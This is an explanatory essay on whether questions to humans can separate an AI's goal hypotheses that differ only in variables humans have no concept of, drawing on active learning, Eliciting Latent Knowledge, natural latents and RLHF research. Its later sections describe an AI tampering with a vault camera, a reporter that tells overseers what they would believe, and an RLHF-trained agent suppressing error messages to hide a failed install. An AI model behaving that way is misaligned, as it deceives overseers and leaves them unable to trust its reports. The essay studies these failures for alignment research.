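# Goal hypotheses that differ only over things humans have no concept of: can any question to a human separate them?

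## Background: learning a goal by asking humans to choose between hypotheses

Nobody knows how to write most human wishes as a formula, so researchers usually have an AI system infer its goal from data about people, such as demonstrations of a task, labelled examples, or choices between two options. The system searches for a utility or reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) that fits the data. Several functions nearly always fit a finite dataset. Each is a goal hypothesis, and two hypotheses that fit the same data can recommend different actions in a new case.

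One remedy is for the system to ask a human a question for which the rival hypotheses predict different answers, then drop the hypothesis that predicted the wrong one. Such a question is called a disambiguation query. The approach works well on many problems, but it depends on the human being able to see the difference between the things the question compares, which can usually be taken for granted on those problems.

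### The tank classifier

The standard example is an old machine-learning fable retold in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. A neural network had supposedly learned to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. But every photo with a tank was taken on a sunny day and every photo without one on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A person looking at the same photos might have noticed that the labels could fit several categories and asked, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" Someone who found pictures easier than words could have made a new picture to distinguish between the categories.

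Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means detecting when the training data leave the right classification open and querying the user only when necessary. In their version of the story, the network sorts Soviet tanks from American ones, and all the Soviet tanks are in sunshine. They want a classifier that can detect that its training data include no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask about that case. The tank story may never have happened, but they also relay an account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier on microscope slides of different bugs. It did remarkably well because the slides came from different days and the bugs could be told apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

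The standard tool is active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a human will label. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps every hypothesis that gave the training data a high enough likelihood. While more than one remains, it looks for an example whose label will eliminate some of them. For example, it might synthesise a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, and the user's label, "American", would rule out the brightness hypothesis. A stricter variant, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, classifies an example only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs a symbol for "ambiguous" and waits for a human label. KWIK's guarantees hold only if the initial set contains a correct hypothesis, and in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

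It matters that the learner considers rival hypotheses rather than only testing the boundary of one. Arbital gives the example of a classifier that already uses brightness to identify tanks and then queries its borderline cases. It shows the user meaningless fields of pixels of medium brightness, the user labels them all "not tanks", and the classifier sets a high brightness threshold for tanks. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates the same failure in a two-class toy problem. A misleading correlation skews the boundary that the model learns, leaving it highly confident across a large region where it is wrong, so a method that queries only uncertain points never queries that region.

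### Finding the cases where hypotheses disagree

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in a forum report for the company Aligned AI, recreated the fable with a real image classifier. They trained it on bright pictures of tanks and dark pictures of forests, which it separated perfectly, but it failed on new pictures without that bias. Their algorithm then found a second, quite different hypothesis about what the labels meant, and picked out the unlabelled images on which the two hypotheses disagreed most strongly. Two pictures, one from each extreme, were enough for a person to see which hypothesis was right. The post is little more than a demonstration, and when a reader asked how the algorithm worked, the reply was that a paper was forthcoming. Several of the same researchers later published *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025).

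A method with the same two stages, and with its workings in full view, comes from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They give a neural network several output heads on a shared body. Every head must fit the labelled data. A further penalty applies to the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which is a measure of how much one prediction tells about another, so training pushes the heads towards statistical independence. Rewarding plain disagreement would not do, because a head that always gave the opposite of its neighbour's output would disagree everywhere while relying on the same feature. The program then scores each unlabelled case x by the total distance between predictions,

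score(x) = Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, summed over pairs of heads i and j,

requests labels for the few highest-scoring cases, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. If the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may become an animal classifier and another a background classifier, and a single labelled photo of a cow in the desert decides between them. In tests where the misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, four labels from the new setting beat two rival methods that had 128.

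Their formal definition treats two functions as the same if they give the same output on every case in the unlabelled set. The method therefore ignores any difference that appears only in cases outside that set.

The same procedure works for goals as well as labels. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" fit the training data equally well. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, moved the coin to random places and saw a normally trained agent run past it. Their own agent, using Aligned AI's algorithm, explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced both reward hypotheses. One bit of human feedback, a choice between two images, is enough to pick the right one. After further training on the selected hypothesis, the agent collected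 the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the normal agent and 55.5% for a policy that always heads right. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without this feedback, collected it in 65.4%.

Current systems construct the questions they ask. CRED (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots, draws a varied set of possible reward functions from its current beliefs and works out the best behaviour under each. It repeats this in different imagined environments to find the pair of behaviours whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty, then shows the person that pair.

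In a study with 25 participants, each of whom answered six such questions per task, the rewards that CRED inferred for a delivery robot had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two older methods. The reward in these experiments is a weighted sum of features, all visible to the participants, such as a route's length, the type of terrain it crosses and the objects a robot arm passes over.

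Other recent work considers how people answer these questions. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or have too little in common, so their method favours pairs that are moderately different. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model the person's attention. In their model, the chance that a person prefers behaviour ξ to its rival grows with Σ βₗ wₗ φₗ(ξ), where φₗ is the amount of feature l in the behaviour, wₗ is how much the person cares about it, and βₗ is how much the person attends to it on this question. If βₗ is zero, the person chooses as if the feature did not exist. If two behaviours differ only in features with zero attention, the answer carries no information. Their remedy is to add an explanation to the question that directs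 the person's attention to a feature, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a bystander.

That remedy works only if the person can pick out the feature once someone points to it. All these methods either start from a list of such features or use images that differ in a way a human can recognise.

### When the AI and the human model the world differently

Alignment researchers use "ontology" to mean the set of variables and categories that a person or an AI uses to model the world. Many of these variables are latent, which means that the person or AI infers them from observations. For example, a doctor who sees a high thermometer reading may infer an infection, which is a latent variable. An ontology mismatch exists when some variables in one model have no simple counterpart in another.

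Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe several ways an AI's concepts might differ from ours. Humans might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI's model contains only atoms. Or the AI might use higher-level abstractions that humans lack, such as principles for forecasting social change that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messier case, in which the AI's internal variables are nothing a human would recognise as abstractions. One reason they give for taking this case seriously is that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise and many they don't.

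In their central scenario, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to humans. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent such tampering to forecast the footage correctly, so Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

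The reporter is hard to train because humans can give reliable answers only for scenarios they understand. The training set is therefore limited to those scenarios, and at least two quite different reporters fit it.

The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human concepts and answers the question from the result. Suppose the predictor has a variable for the contents of every point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks which human value they correspond to. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, works out what a human would believe on seeing them, and outputs that belief.

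The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training set, because the human's beliefs in those scenarios are true. They therefore have the same error, and the training data doesn't favor either one. If the human labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has lower error because it reproduces them. The two give different answers later, when the AI finds a plan whose deception no human could detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond was stolen, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

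As in the tank problem, two hypotheses fit the same set of labels. The usual fix is to label cases on which the hypotheses disagree, but it fails here because the two reporters disagree exactly when the human is fooled. If the human labels one of those cases, the label will favour the human simulator.

### A hospital with a variable nobody can name

In the SmartVault, the human has the concept of a missing diamond and lacks only the evidence. The problem is harder when the human lacks the concept, and a tiny example is enough to show this harder problem.

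A hospital AI has human overseers who describe each patient as well (H = 1) or ill (H = 0). The AI's model also contains a latent variable L, which is either 0 or 1 and which no human concept expresses. The describable state of a patient, meaning the state as far as human concepts can express it, is therefore just H; the translation map from the AI's model to the human one keeps H and discards L. Two goal hypotheses have survived the training data:

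- Goal A values H.
- Goal B values H + 2(L − 0.5).

| Patient in the AI's model | What the overseers see | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1, L = 1 | well | 1 | 2 |
| H = 1, L = 0 | well | 1 | 0 |
| H = 0, L = 1 | ill | 0 | 1 |
| H = 0, L = 0 | ill | 0 | −1 |

In the training data, L is 1 for half of the well patients and half of the ill ones, so 2(L − 0.5) averages zero in both groups. Under either goal, a well patient is worth 1 on average and an ill patient is worth 0. So records of how much the overseers value each describable state fit A and B equally well.

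The goals can rank treatments differently once the AI can influence L. Suppose one treatment leaves 90% of patients well and doesn't change L, which is at 1 half the time. It scores 0.9 under both goals. A second treatment leaves only 60% well but sets L to 1 in everybody. It scores 0.6 under goal A and 1.6 under goal B, so an AI acting on B would choose it, and 300 more patients in every thousand would stay ill. Whether that would be a disaster or an improvement depends on whether L matters, which the set-up leaves open.

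A program that looks for disagreement between the goals can easily find some here. It could compare two well patients, one with L at 1 and one with L at 0. Goal A is indifferent between them and goal B prefers the first by two points, but the overseers see identical descriptions. It could also compare an ill patient with L at 1 to a well patient with L at 0. The goals predict opposite answers for this pair, and the overseers will pick the well patient. A naive program would count that as evidence for A, but people who cared about L without having any concept of it would have given the same answer, based on the averages they know.

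The two most obvious questions fail to tell A from B, and the second fails in a way that could be mistaken for success. This doesn't prove that every question fails, because overseers can answer questions about many things besides pairs of patients, and they can learn.

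## Testing whether a disagreement lies beyond human concepts

The hospital overseers can't tell a well patient with L at 1 from a well patient with L at 0, because the example stipulates that no human concept expresses L. A designer working with a real system knows only that two goal hypotheses disagree and that people can't choose sensibly between the options. People can also fail to choose sensibly for reasons that are much easier to fix than a missing concept.

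The disagreement may be over a hidden fact, such as a theft from the SmartVault that a hacked camera conceals. If asked whether the outcome is good, the owner understands the question but confidently gives the wrong answer.

Another is a missing word, where the person lacks the concept but can build it from concepts they have. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can still understand "living things too small to see, which spread between people and make them ill", and can say whether they would want fewer of them.

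The remaining possibility is that the variable has no counterpart, meaning people can't build the concept out of anything they have. A real example is hard to give, because if a reader could follow it, people could build the concept. That is why the hospital's variable is named only by a letter.

| Gap | Example | What it does to a disambiguation query |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | The person understands the question and answers from appearances, so the answer favours the wrong hypothesis |
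| Missing word | Bacteria, for someone who has never heard of them | The options seem the same until the question includes a definition, and then the answer is informative |
| No counterpart | L in the hospital | The options seem the same however the designer words the question, so the answer carries no information about L |

Whether people only lack a word for something or have no matching concept depends partly on how much time they have. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why training a network and doing science should yield the same knowledge for the same effort. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, and suggest that a model that can also explain the folding might take far more effort to train. Humans might be able to develop a concept within fifty years but still lack it for a question they must answer this week.

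### The translation map

Paul Christiano has set out the relation between the human's model and the AI's model formally. The human's model has four parts:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world in human terms, such as which objects exist and how they move
- P, a probability distribution over those histories
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos
- O, a function that gives the observation each history would produce

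A person who sees a video ω considers the histories s for which O(s) = ω, weights them by P, and uses these weighted histories to answer questions.

The AI's model has the same form but its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. The two models share only the observations Ω, since the human and the AI can watch the same video.

The translation map c takes each history in S′ to a history in S. It might group particles into objects or sort plants into the categories that humans use. To answer a question honestly, the AI works out what probably happened in its own terms, applies c, and reads the answer from the resulting history in S.

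The map usually sends many AI histories to the same human history, discarding the differences between them. In Christiano's example, the AI models bacteria and the human doesn't. The map drops all the information about which bacteria live where, so their effects turn into noise. In the human history, Alice is "sick", and sickness behaves unpredictably. If people lacked even the concept of sickness, as they might lack a concept for the effects of some new kind of tiny machine, Alice's cough would be noise too. Christiano also considers a plan that fills the world with tiny machines that could easily overpower humans and whose computations already steer the future. When the map translates this into a human history, humans appear to be in control.

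We can use this notation to define the gaps exactly, starting with two outcomes x and y in the AI's model that the goal hypotheses rank differently.

- If c(x) and c(y) differ, and O′(x) and O′(y) differ in a way people can notice, an ordinary query should work.
- If c(x) and c(y) differ but O′(x) = O′(y), the outcomes differ in human terms and look the same on camera. This is a hidden fact.
- If c(x) = c(y), but people could extend their concepts so that a new map separates x from y, they have a missing word.
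- If c(x) = c(y) and no extension within reach separates them, the variable has no counterpart.

Nobody can write c down. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise way to specify the functions that make it up, or even to say why we should expect such functions to exist. A designer who trains a network to compute c may get the human simulator instead. The simulator maps "the diamond is there" and "someone hacked the camera to show a diamond" to the same human history, so a fact hidden from the human looks the same as a variable with no human counterpart. A designer who trusted this map would wrongly conclude that humans can't understand theft.

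A cause that humans can't understand can still make a difference that they can. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines inside Bob's brain. When Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines make him say 7. Nobody expected an explanation beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an AI's account of it. Then Alice asks for the capital of France. A machine has replaced part of Bob's brain, and it works out the answer and makes him say "Paris". An AI would be wrong to report that Bob said this because he learned it in school. Humans may have no concept of the machine, but they can understand that Bob didn't answer from memory. So a designer who suspects that a variable has no counterpart among human concepts should first check whether it makes some ordinary explanation false.

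When it doesn't, Christiano and colleagues are content for the AI to attribute the event to chance or to something beyond the human's understanding, partly because Christiano expects such events to cause trouble only through consequences that people do understand. Most of their work on eliciting knowledge is therefore about hidden facts.

Christiano and colleagues also discuss a case in which a human concept belongs to a mistaken theory. Suppose the overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause. The map from the AI's model to a crude human concept can therefore carry a good deal of information, though they accept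 that the boundaries are fuzzy.

### Which mismatches are likely

The kinds of ontology mismatch that Christiano and colleagues describe lead to different gaps. They use a mismatch in fundamental physics as a source of simple examples but don't think it is very likely. If it did happen, they think human science would be unusually well placed to catch up, and a good translation would probably be relatively easy to pick out. So this kind of mismatch would mostly leave humans missing words.

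When there is a mismatch in higher-level abstractions, people may or may not be able to learn the missing concept. Economists built the concept of inflation to abstract over millions of individual decisions, and anyone can learn it. But another abstraction might be useful to a machine and too intricate for a person to hold in mind.

Christiano and colleagues offered only sketches of the "messy" mismatches that worried them most. Rules for how to think might be mixed with beliefs about particular things, or the AI might reason directly about a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. L might then be spread across thousands of internal quantities, with no short description in any language, instead of being a single variable with two values. This is the most plausible source of variables with no human counterpart, but the worry rests on how little anyone understood the insides of language models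 in 2021. Christiano and colleagues also considered it plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts, and said they didn't know enough to be confident either way.

### What the gap looks like in people's answers

Since the designer doesn't have c, much of the evidence has to come from how people respond to the queries.

A program has to render two options as text, pictures or video before a person can compare them. If the options differ only in a variable that doesn't affect the rendering, the two renderings will be identical. The designer can check for this without asking anyone, and can then discard the query or look for another way to show the options.

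More often, the renderings will differ for some irrelevant reason. Suppose the hospital's program writes a short note on each patient, and the notes for patients with L at 1 happen to be longer. Overseers who like thorough notes will keep choosing those patients, and their consistent answers will look like strong support for goal B. To guard against this, the designer can vary the length, wording and order of the notes independently of L. If the overseers then stop favoring patients with L at 1, their earlier choices were due to the notes rather than to L.

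Once these cues are gone, the answers should fall to chance. In 200 comparisons, overseers who can't detect L will choose the patient with L at 1 about 100 times, and between 86 and 114 times in roughly 95% of such experiments. If the designer shows them the same pairs a month later, they will agree with their earlier choices about half the time. An overseer who always picks the patient on the left will seem perfectly consistent until the designer swaps the sides, and will then reverse every choice.

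Answers at chance are still ambiguous, because overseers who understood L completely but didn't care about it would also choose at random, and in that case goal A would be right. The designer can separate ignorance from indifference by asking people to recognise L instead of valuing it. For example, the program could show three patients, two of whom have the same value of L, and ask which is the odd one out. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. Someone who does much better than that and still has no preference between the patients may well be indifferent to L. Someone who does no better than guessing can't detect L, so their lack of preference isn't evidence about whether it matters.

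If people fail at recognition, the designer can try the possible remedies in order of cost:

1. Point to the feature. A person who has merely overlooked it, as in Merker and colleagues' model of attention, should then start to notice it.
2. Provide better evidence, such as a second camera or a direct inspection. If this makes the answers stable, the problem was a hidden fact.
3. Offer a definition in familiar terms and repeat the odd-one-out test on new cases. If people now pass, they had a missing word. It's important to use new cases, because a bad definition can also produce stable answers by drawing attention to some other feature that happened to go with L in the old ones.

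If every attempt to convey the machine's concept to people fails, perhaps including a whole course of lessons, then humans probably have no counterpart to it. The designer can never quite confirm this, because someone may later find a definition that works, which would refute it immediately.

### Could any variable really have no counterpart?

Some philosophers would deny that any disagreement lies beyond human concepts. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable into our own. To count as a conceptual scheme, he reasoned, it would have to fit the facts, which means its sentences would have to be largely true. So an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. But our grasp of truth in another language depends on translation. We understand what it takes for "Schnee ist weiss"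 to be true because we can say in our own language that snow is white. Without a translation, we have no idea what we are claiming when we call the alien sentences true.

Davidson also considered partial failures of translation, and argued that no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in opinion. To interpret other people at all, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. Given that assumption, we can often explain an odd remark as either a strange belief or a strange use of a word. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat, we may decide that he uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch.

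I don't think this argument rules out L.

Davidson's argument is aimed at whole conceptual schemes, and the hospital AI shares patients, illness and most of the rest of the world with its overseers. The argument also concerns speakers whose sentences we try to interpret, whereas L is an internal quantity that may never appear in any sentence. Still, it raises a fair challenge. If nobody can say anything about what L responds to, why believe that L describes the world and isn't just a quirk of the computation? The best answer would be evidence that L helps the AI predict. If the AI's forecasts get worse when an engineer removes L, then L probably tracks something real, whether or not anyone can say what.

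A simpler objection is that people can always describe a variable by its causal role. "Whatever makes this unit fire" is ordinary English, and it can pick out L exactly. Doctors could talk about whatever was passing from patient to patient long before anyone saw a virus. Christiano likewise allows that a realistic human model can include thoughts such as "something strange is making Alice cough".

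But suppose we use this description to ask the overseer, "Would you prefer this patient to have the property that makes unit 4,071 fire?" She understands every word but has no basis for an answer, because the description lets her refer to L without letting her recognise it or know anything that would bear on its value. "No counterpart" should therefore mean that no available concept lets people recognise or weigh the variable, even if they can refer to it. Being able to refer to it is still useful, because an investigator can collect the patients for whom the unit fires and look for something they share.

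### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical reason for optimism in *Natural Latents*. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and ask when one agent can still be sure that its latent variables translate into another's.

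Their agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two moments in time. The agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but each uses its own latent variable to explain them. The theorem relies on two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Everything that links the two observables goes through the latent. Both agents' latents must satisfy this.
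- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature from either of two well-separated portions. Once you know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one portion doesn't help you predict the detailed state of the other.

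Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Intuitively, if her latent is natural, information about it is present in both X₁ and X₂. Anything the two have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so his must contain hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection to X₂, and he could also use X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

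The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of a batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's median is 0.058 bits, so given the coin's bias, the uncertainty about the median is at most about 0.12 bits.

For the hospital, the theorem is most useful in reverse. Let the AI be Alice and the overseers be Bob. If L is not a function of anything in the overseers' model, then for any pair of observables at least one assumption must fail:

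- L may not be natural. For example, it may leave a trace in a patient's blood and nowhere else.
- The overseers' model may leave some connection between the observables unexplained. This is a hopeful sign, because people can notice an unexplained pattern and look for a concept that accounts for it.
- The overseers and the AI may make different predictions. This could be common, since a capable AI will often forecast better than people do.

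The guarantee also concerns only information, not understanding. If Bob's latent is a complete record of X₁, the temperature of the gas is a function of his latent even if he has no concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which natural latents. Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable with the same result, and the observables are independent once you know that quantity. Many real systems approximately meet these conditions, but there is no obvious reason why the variables in a messy mismatch should.

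Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that minds tend to converge on the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word might refer to. Researchers can merge separate neural networks, and they find many human-interpretable features inside them. This is good evidence about common concepts but weaker evidence about the leftover variables, which are the ones that matter here.

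### What current models represent but do not put into words

The most direct recent evidence on the leftovers comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, a tool called the Jacobian lens finds a direction in the model's internal activity that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they make up the verbalisable part of the activity.

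This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. The study's other results are evidence against the idea that the other 90% is beyond human concepts.

Most of the model's representation of a concept lies outside the verbalisable part, even when the concept has an ordinary English name. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity when they asked it to talk about a given concept, and only 6–7% of the variance specific to that concept was verbalisable. That small share had far more influence on what the model said than the rest did. When they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to replace its choice with another, swapping the verbalisable component brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

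They also examined the model's features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate components. Most of the features outside the verbalisable part dealt with low-level syntax and bookkeeping. A linguist or programmer could describe many of these features.

In the clearest case, the model used a character count, which anyone can understand, without verbalising it. When it continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Altering the numbers in the lens changed this answer to "65", but the same kind of alteration had no effect on where the model broke lines. The pattern held across eleven passages.

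An older study, *Asking without Telling* (2020), similarly suggests that standard labels can omit distinctions people easily understand. It examined BERT and ELMo, two early language models, by training a yes-or-no classifier that had to sort its inputs into subclasses of its own making. Some subclasses matched categories that linguists already used, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others drew distinctions missing from the standard labels, such as between large and small numbers. A program that checked the subclasses only against those labels might have wrongly flagged that difference as alien.

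These findings show that many unspoken variables can be put into words, but not that all of them can. Gurnee and colleagues report that at some positions the top words in the lens make no sense to them. They don't know whether these words are noise, concepts that need more than one word, or real content they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens. The lens is also poorly suited to finding a variable with no matching human concept, because each of its directions corresponds to a piece of human vocabulary. Such a variable might show up as a jumble of words, or not at all.

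Goals A and B assign different values to patients who differ only in L, so comparing the goals picks out L without needing a word for it. A designer could ask the AI to describe the internal activity that drives this disagreement, then test whether people can correctly apply any description it gives to new cases. If they can, the overseers only lacked a word for L.

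## What human answers can and cannot reveal about the goal

Suppose the hospital's designer has run these tests. Removing L makes the AI's forecasts worse, so L tracks something real, but the overseers can't recognise it and no definition has helped. If the overseers' answers depend only on the describable state, no question to them can separate goal A (which values H) from goal B (which values H + 2(L − 0.5)), even a question that doesn't require anyone to understand L.

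### Why every answer leaves the odds unchanged

The argument needs two conditions:

- An answer depends only on which describable states the options lead to, with what probabilities, and on how much the overseers value those states.
- The two goals have the same expected value in every describable state. This expectation averages over whatever the description leaves out, in the proportions that people are used to.

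Both conditions hold in the hospital. L is evenly split, so under either goal a well patient is worth 1 on average and an ill patient 0.

The rest takes three steps.

1. The probability of any answer is some function of the question and of the values that the overseers attach to "well" and "ill". Those values are 1 and 0 whichever goal is right, so every answer has the same probability under A as under B.
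2. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after an answer equal the odds before it, multiplied by the probability of that answer under A and divided by its probability under B. The two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay where they were.
3. The learner may use earlier answers to choose its next question. Those answers were equally likely under both goals, so step 2 applies again, and it applies just as well to the millionth question.

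The argument holds even if the overseers are careless or inconsistent, because the function in step 1 can include fatigue, haste and bias. The answer can be a choice, a rating or a long essay, as long as it comes from the overseers' values for describable states.

The designer could try a pair of plans chosen to make the goals disagree as sharply as possible:

| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient is well | 0.9 | 0.8 |
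| Value of L | 0 | 1 |
| Value under goal A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Value under goal B | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Value as the overseers judge it, whichever goal is right | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Under the logistic rule, a common model of human choice, a person picks X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the value of X minus the value of Y as that person sees them. A "temperature" can rescale d to make people more or less erratic; here it is 1. The overseers see a difference of 0.1, so they pick X with probability 0.525. This probability is the same under A and B, so a learner that starts with even odds between them and understands the overseers' position still has even odds after the answer.

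The limit doesn't depend on the even split of L, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose L is at 1 in 80% of well patients and 20% of ill ones, and the overseers' values reflect those averages. Under goal B, the average well patient is worth 1.6 and the average ill patient −0.6, a gap of 2.2, compared with a gap of 1 under goal A. Offered one well and one ill patient, the overseers would choose the well one with probability 0.90 if B is right and 0.73 if A is right. A learner could therefore tell A from B by asking repeatedly, provided it already knows how erratic the overseers are.

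But a third goal, 2.2H − 0.6, ignores L and has the same averages as B, so human answers can't separate the two. Every goal that gives weight to L has a counterpart like this, which a designer can construct by replacing each state's value with the average value of all the states that share its description.

### False confidence from a wrong model of the overseer

Even odds are an honest result. The learner does worse if it wrongly assumes that the overseers can see L.

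Such a learner assigns a probability of 0.525 to people with goal A choosing plan X, as before. But it models people with goal B as comparing −0.1 with 1.8, which gives them a probability of only 0.130 of choosing X. When an overseer picks X, the learner's probability for A therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.525/(0.525 + 0.130) = 0.80.

If the overseer picks Y instead, belief in A falls to 0.35. This doesn't cancel the first error, because overseers choose X slightly more than half the time whichever goal is right, and each X raises the learner's belief in A more than each Y lowers it. After twenty answers split evenly between the plans, the learner gives odds of about 2,700 to 1 in favour of A. It would reach the same odds if B were right, so asking more people makes it more certain without giving it evidence about which goal is right.

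The error is also hard to detect from the answers, because the model's predictions fit them perfectly. People who see L and hold goal A choose X 52.5% of the time, and so do people who are blind to L and hold goal B. Evidence that the overseers are blind to L has to come from another source, such as the odd-one-out test.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mistake in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models. In RLHF, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The usual version assumes that people see everything that happened. If they see only part of it, RLHF trains the AI to produce whatever looks best to them.

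In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The human reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed CUDA installation leaves no trace. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. With the rewards in their experiments, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to suppress errors unless the human thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

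Suppose observations are deterministic and this kind of training settles on a policy that looks better to the human than any truly optimal one. They prove that this policy must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly optimal policy. In "deceptive inflation", the human overestimates the outcome by more than under the optimal policy, which makes the policy look better. In "overjustification", the agent accepts a worse outcome to stop the human underestimating it, for example by printing long logs that nobody wants.

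If goal B is right, a hospital AI that chooses plan X shows both faults by these definitions. The overseers overvalue X by 1.0, and they would have undervalued Y by 1.0. The word "deceptive" fits badly, though, because the AI could not have corrected the overseers using the concepts they have.

### The belief matrix

The obvious fix is to tell the learner what the overseers can and can't see. Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much this helps.

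Their basic object is a table of beliefs. Each row is something the human might observe and each column is something that might really have happened. The entry is the probability that the human gives to that column on seeing that row. They call this matrix **B**, but since B is already a goal here, call it M. If G lists the true value, or "return", of everything that might have happened, then M·G lists the value that the human expects on each observation. People choose between two observations o and o′ according to the logistic rule:

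P(choose o over o′) = σ(β[(M·G)(o) − (M·G)(o′)]),

where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably they pick the option they think is better.

The human's choices depend on G only through M·G, so adding to G any function G′ for which M·G′ is zero changes no choice probability. The set of all such functions, called the kernel of M, describes what the human's answers cannot determine about G.

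In many problems, a return is the sum of rewards collected at successive moments, so only some functions are possible returns. Lang and colleagues prove that, with a correct M and unlimited comparisons, the returns that fit the answers are exactly those of the form G + G′ + c, where c is any constant and G′ is a possible sum of rewards that lies in the kernel. They call the set of such G′ the ambiguity.

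For the hospital, the belief matrix has two rows:

| The overseers see | H = 1, L = 1 | H = 1, L = 0 | H = 0, L = 1 | H = 0, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| ill | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the columns in the same order, goal B minus goal A is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the first row by this vector gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and multiplying the second row by it also gives 0, so the difference between the goals lies in the kernel. Each case here is a single state, so any function is a possible return and the refinement excludes nothing.

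If a function lies in the kernel, so does every multiple of it. The answers therefore fit every goal of the form H + 2k(L − 0.5), for any number k, not just A and B. If k is negative, L is harmful. So the answers don't determine whether the learner should raise or lower L, or whether L matters more than health.

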